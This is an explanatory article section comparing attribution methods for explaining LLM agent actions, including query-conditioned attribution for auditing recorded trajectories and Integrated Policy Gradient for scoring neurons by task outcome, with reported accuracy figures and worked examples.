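An action can have several explanations that answer different questions. For "heat egg 1 with microwave 1", the goal explains why the agent heats something, while an earlier action explains why it uses egg 1. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind Jacobian Scopes) therefore makes the question part of the input. The method identifies where the relevant information or instruction first took effect, called the source, and the later steps that carried it to the action.

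They designed the method for agents whose model is available only through an interface, so a small open model reads the recorded trajectory instead:

1. Write an alternative to the agent's action that leaves out whatever the question is about. If the question is where a ZIP code came from, the alternative is to act without committing to that ZIP code.
2. Show the small model the history and ask it to choose between the real action and the alternative, labelled A and B.
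3. Compute how much the model prefers the real action, then swap the labels and average the two results.
4. Take the gradient of this preference with respect to each token in the history.
5. Increase the scores of tokens whose embeddings resemble those in the question.
6. Add up the scores within each step and divide by the square root of its number of tokens, so that long steps don't win by length alone.

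Three small models separately look for the most important step. If they agree, that step becomes the source; otherwise, a slightly larger model chooses the source from their top candidates. The method then adds up to four later steps as intermediate evidence.

The comparison with an alternative follows Yin and Neubig's contrastive explanations. The method uses the plain gradient at the real input rather than an average along a path, and it ignores the gradient's sign. Its scores don't add up to any total, but it needs only two forward passes and one backward pass per small model, whereas the methods that remove or add text needed 41 to 64 forward passes on average.

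Liu and colleagues tested it on 1,041 questions about actions by GPT-4.1 and compared it with simply asking a large language model for the source:

| Question | Correct source, three small models | Correct source, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed the action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| How did an earlier failure lead to it? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Where did a value in it come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
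| What led to an unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |
| All questions | 64.5% | 60.4% |

The overall lead is small, and the confidence intervals overlap. The differences between kinds of question are much larger. In one failure, a customer asks the agent to find an address in past orders. The ZIP code first appears in a tool's output at step 12, the agent uses it to change an order at step 17, and at step 18 it updates the customer's account. The method identifies step 17, rather than step 12, as the source of the ZIP code in the account update. Of its wrong answers to questions about values, 73.3% were later mentions of the right information. A gradient can show that a mention matters to the choice, but not which mention came first.

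The ranking depends on the question asked about the action. Liu and colleagues kept the action the same but asked about a different relation, for example which policy was behind the action instead of where a value came from. A measure of how highly the original source ranked fell from 0.671 to 0.355. The same measure was 0.695 for the source that answered the new question.

Liu and colleagues computed Qian and colleagues' component score on these questions with the same small models, and it did poorly. With the model Granite, it ranked the right source first in 0.1% of cases but in the top three in 42%. This would happen if the same component nearly always came first. The opening message is a likely candidate, since adding it takes the model from no context to some context.

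It is less clear what the results imply about the agent's own model. Liu and colleagues also tested actions by Qwen3.5-9B, whose gradients were available. Some smaller models found the labelled sources better than Qwen3.5-9B did, though these models would often have acted differently. This is convenient for an auditor, but it suggests the labels reflect the logic of the written record. Liu and colleagues distinguish their traces from causal explanations of the acting model's computation.

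### Integrated Policy Gradient

*From Outcome to Representation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes the target of integrated gradients from the next token to the final outcome. Its method, Integrated Policy Gradient, scores neurons or sparse autoencoder features instead of words in the prompt. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once.

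Whether an answer is correct has no gradient. The method gets around this with a standard technique from reinforcement learning, the policy gradient, which uses the outcome as a weight:

1. The model writes out solutions to a question, and a checker scores each one.
2. Each solution gets an advantage, which is positive if it did better than expected and negative if it did worse.
3. For every token in a solution, the method computes integrated gradients of the token's log-probability, from a baseline where the internal components are zero.
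4. It multiplies these attributions by the advantage and adds them up over the solution.
5. It averages the results over many questions and picks the highest-scoring components.

Let $h_{t,i}$ be the value of component $i$ when the model writes token $a_t$, and $h'_{t,i}$ its baseline value. Let $s_t$ be the text so far and $A_t$ the advantage. For one solution, the score is

$$\mathrm{IPG}_i = \sum_t A_t \,(h_{t,i} - h'_{t,i}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial}{\partial h_{t,i}} \log \pi\big(a_t \mid s_t;\, h'_t + \alpha(h_t - h'_t)\big)\, d\alpha$$

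For example, suppose a neuron raises the log-probability of the model's tokens by 2 in both a correct solution with advantage +1 and a wrong solution with advantage −1. Its advantage-weighted total is zero, but ordinary integrated gradients would give it a high score in both solutions.

Li and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, science, programming and common-sense questions. Switching off the features it selected lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on the MATH-500 problems from 63.0% to 28.8%, compared with 59.8% for random features. On a test of general instructions, switching off the selected features had no more effect than switching off random ones. These results are good evidence that the method finds components the model needs for reasoning.

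Strengthening the selected components helped less, raising accuracy on MATH-500 to 66.0%. Part of the gain on some other tests may not be specific to the method, since strengthening random neurons also helped there.

Another test compared each method's top 5% of neurons with those that an intervention identified as important. The overlap was 30.5% for Integrated Policy Gradient, 9.1% for ordinary integrated gradients and 6.4% for random selection. Ordinary integrated gradients did little better than chance, but it explains individual tokens, so it did not use information about which solutions were correct. Even with that information, Integrated Policy Gradient missed more than two-thirds of the neurons that the intervention identified.

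Li and colleagues did not test agents, but their method could extend to them. The advantage would be calculated from whether the task succeeded. The method would not need gradients through the simulator, because it uses the outcome only as a weight. A researcher could also score the words of each scene description instead of neurons.

The main problem would be telling harmful steps from harmless ones. If every action in the failed potato attempt has the same negative weight, an early, harmless trip to the microwave counts against the agent as much as taking the tomato. Averaging over many attempts would help, because harmless actions also occur in successful ones, but the result would no longer explain why one attempt failed.

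### Comparing the methods

The four methods score different things and need different access to the agent's model:

| Method | What it scores | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients over the description | Words in the current description | The agent's own model, with gradients | The goal, past actions, earlier descriptions and the outcome |
| Agentic attribution | Components of the trajectory, then sentences | The probability the model gives to a chosen action | Early components that matter only together with later ones, and the outcome |
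| Query-conditioned attribution | Steps in the recorded history | The record, a question and small open models | Differences between the small models and the agent's model, and the first of several mentions |
| Integrated Policy Gradient | Neurons or features | The agent's own model, with gradients, and scored attempts | Which words or steps decided a single attempt |

Agentic attribution doesn't need gradients, but it needs an interface that returns more than generated text. Query-conditioned attribution works with generated text alone, though it explains the record instead of the model.

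None of these methods can score the potato that Florence-2 left out of its description, just as they can't score the missing egg. A researcher could instead add "potato" to the first description and let the agent continue. If the agent then heats the potato and puts it in the fridge, the omission was enough to cause the failure. If it still takes the tomato, the language model would probably have failed even with an accurate description.
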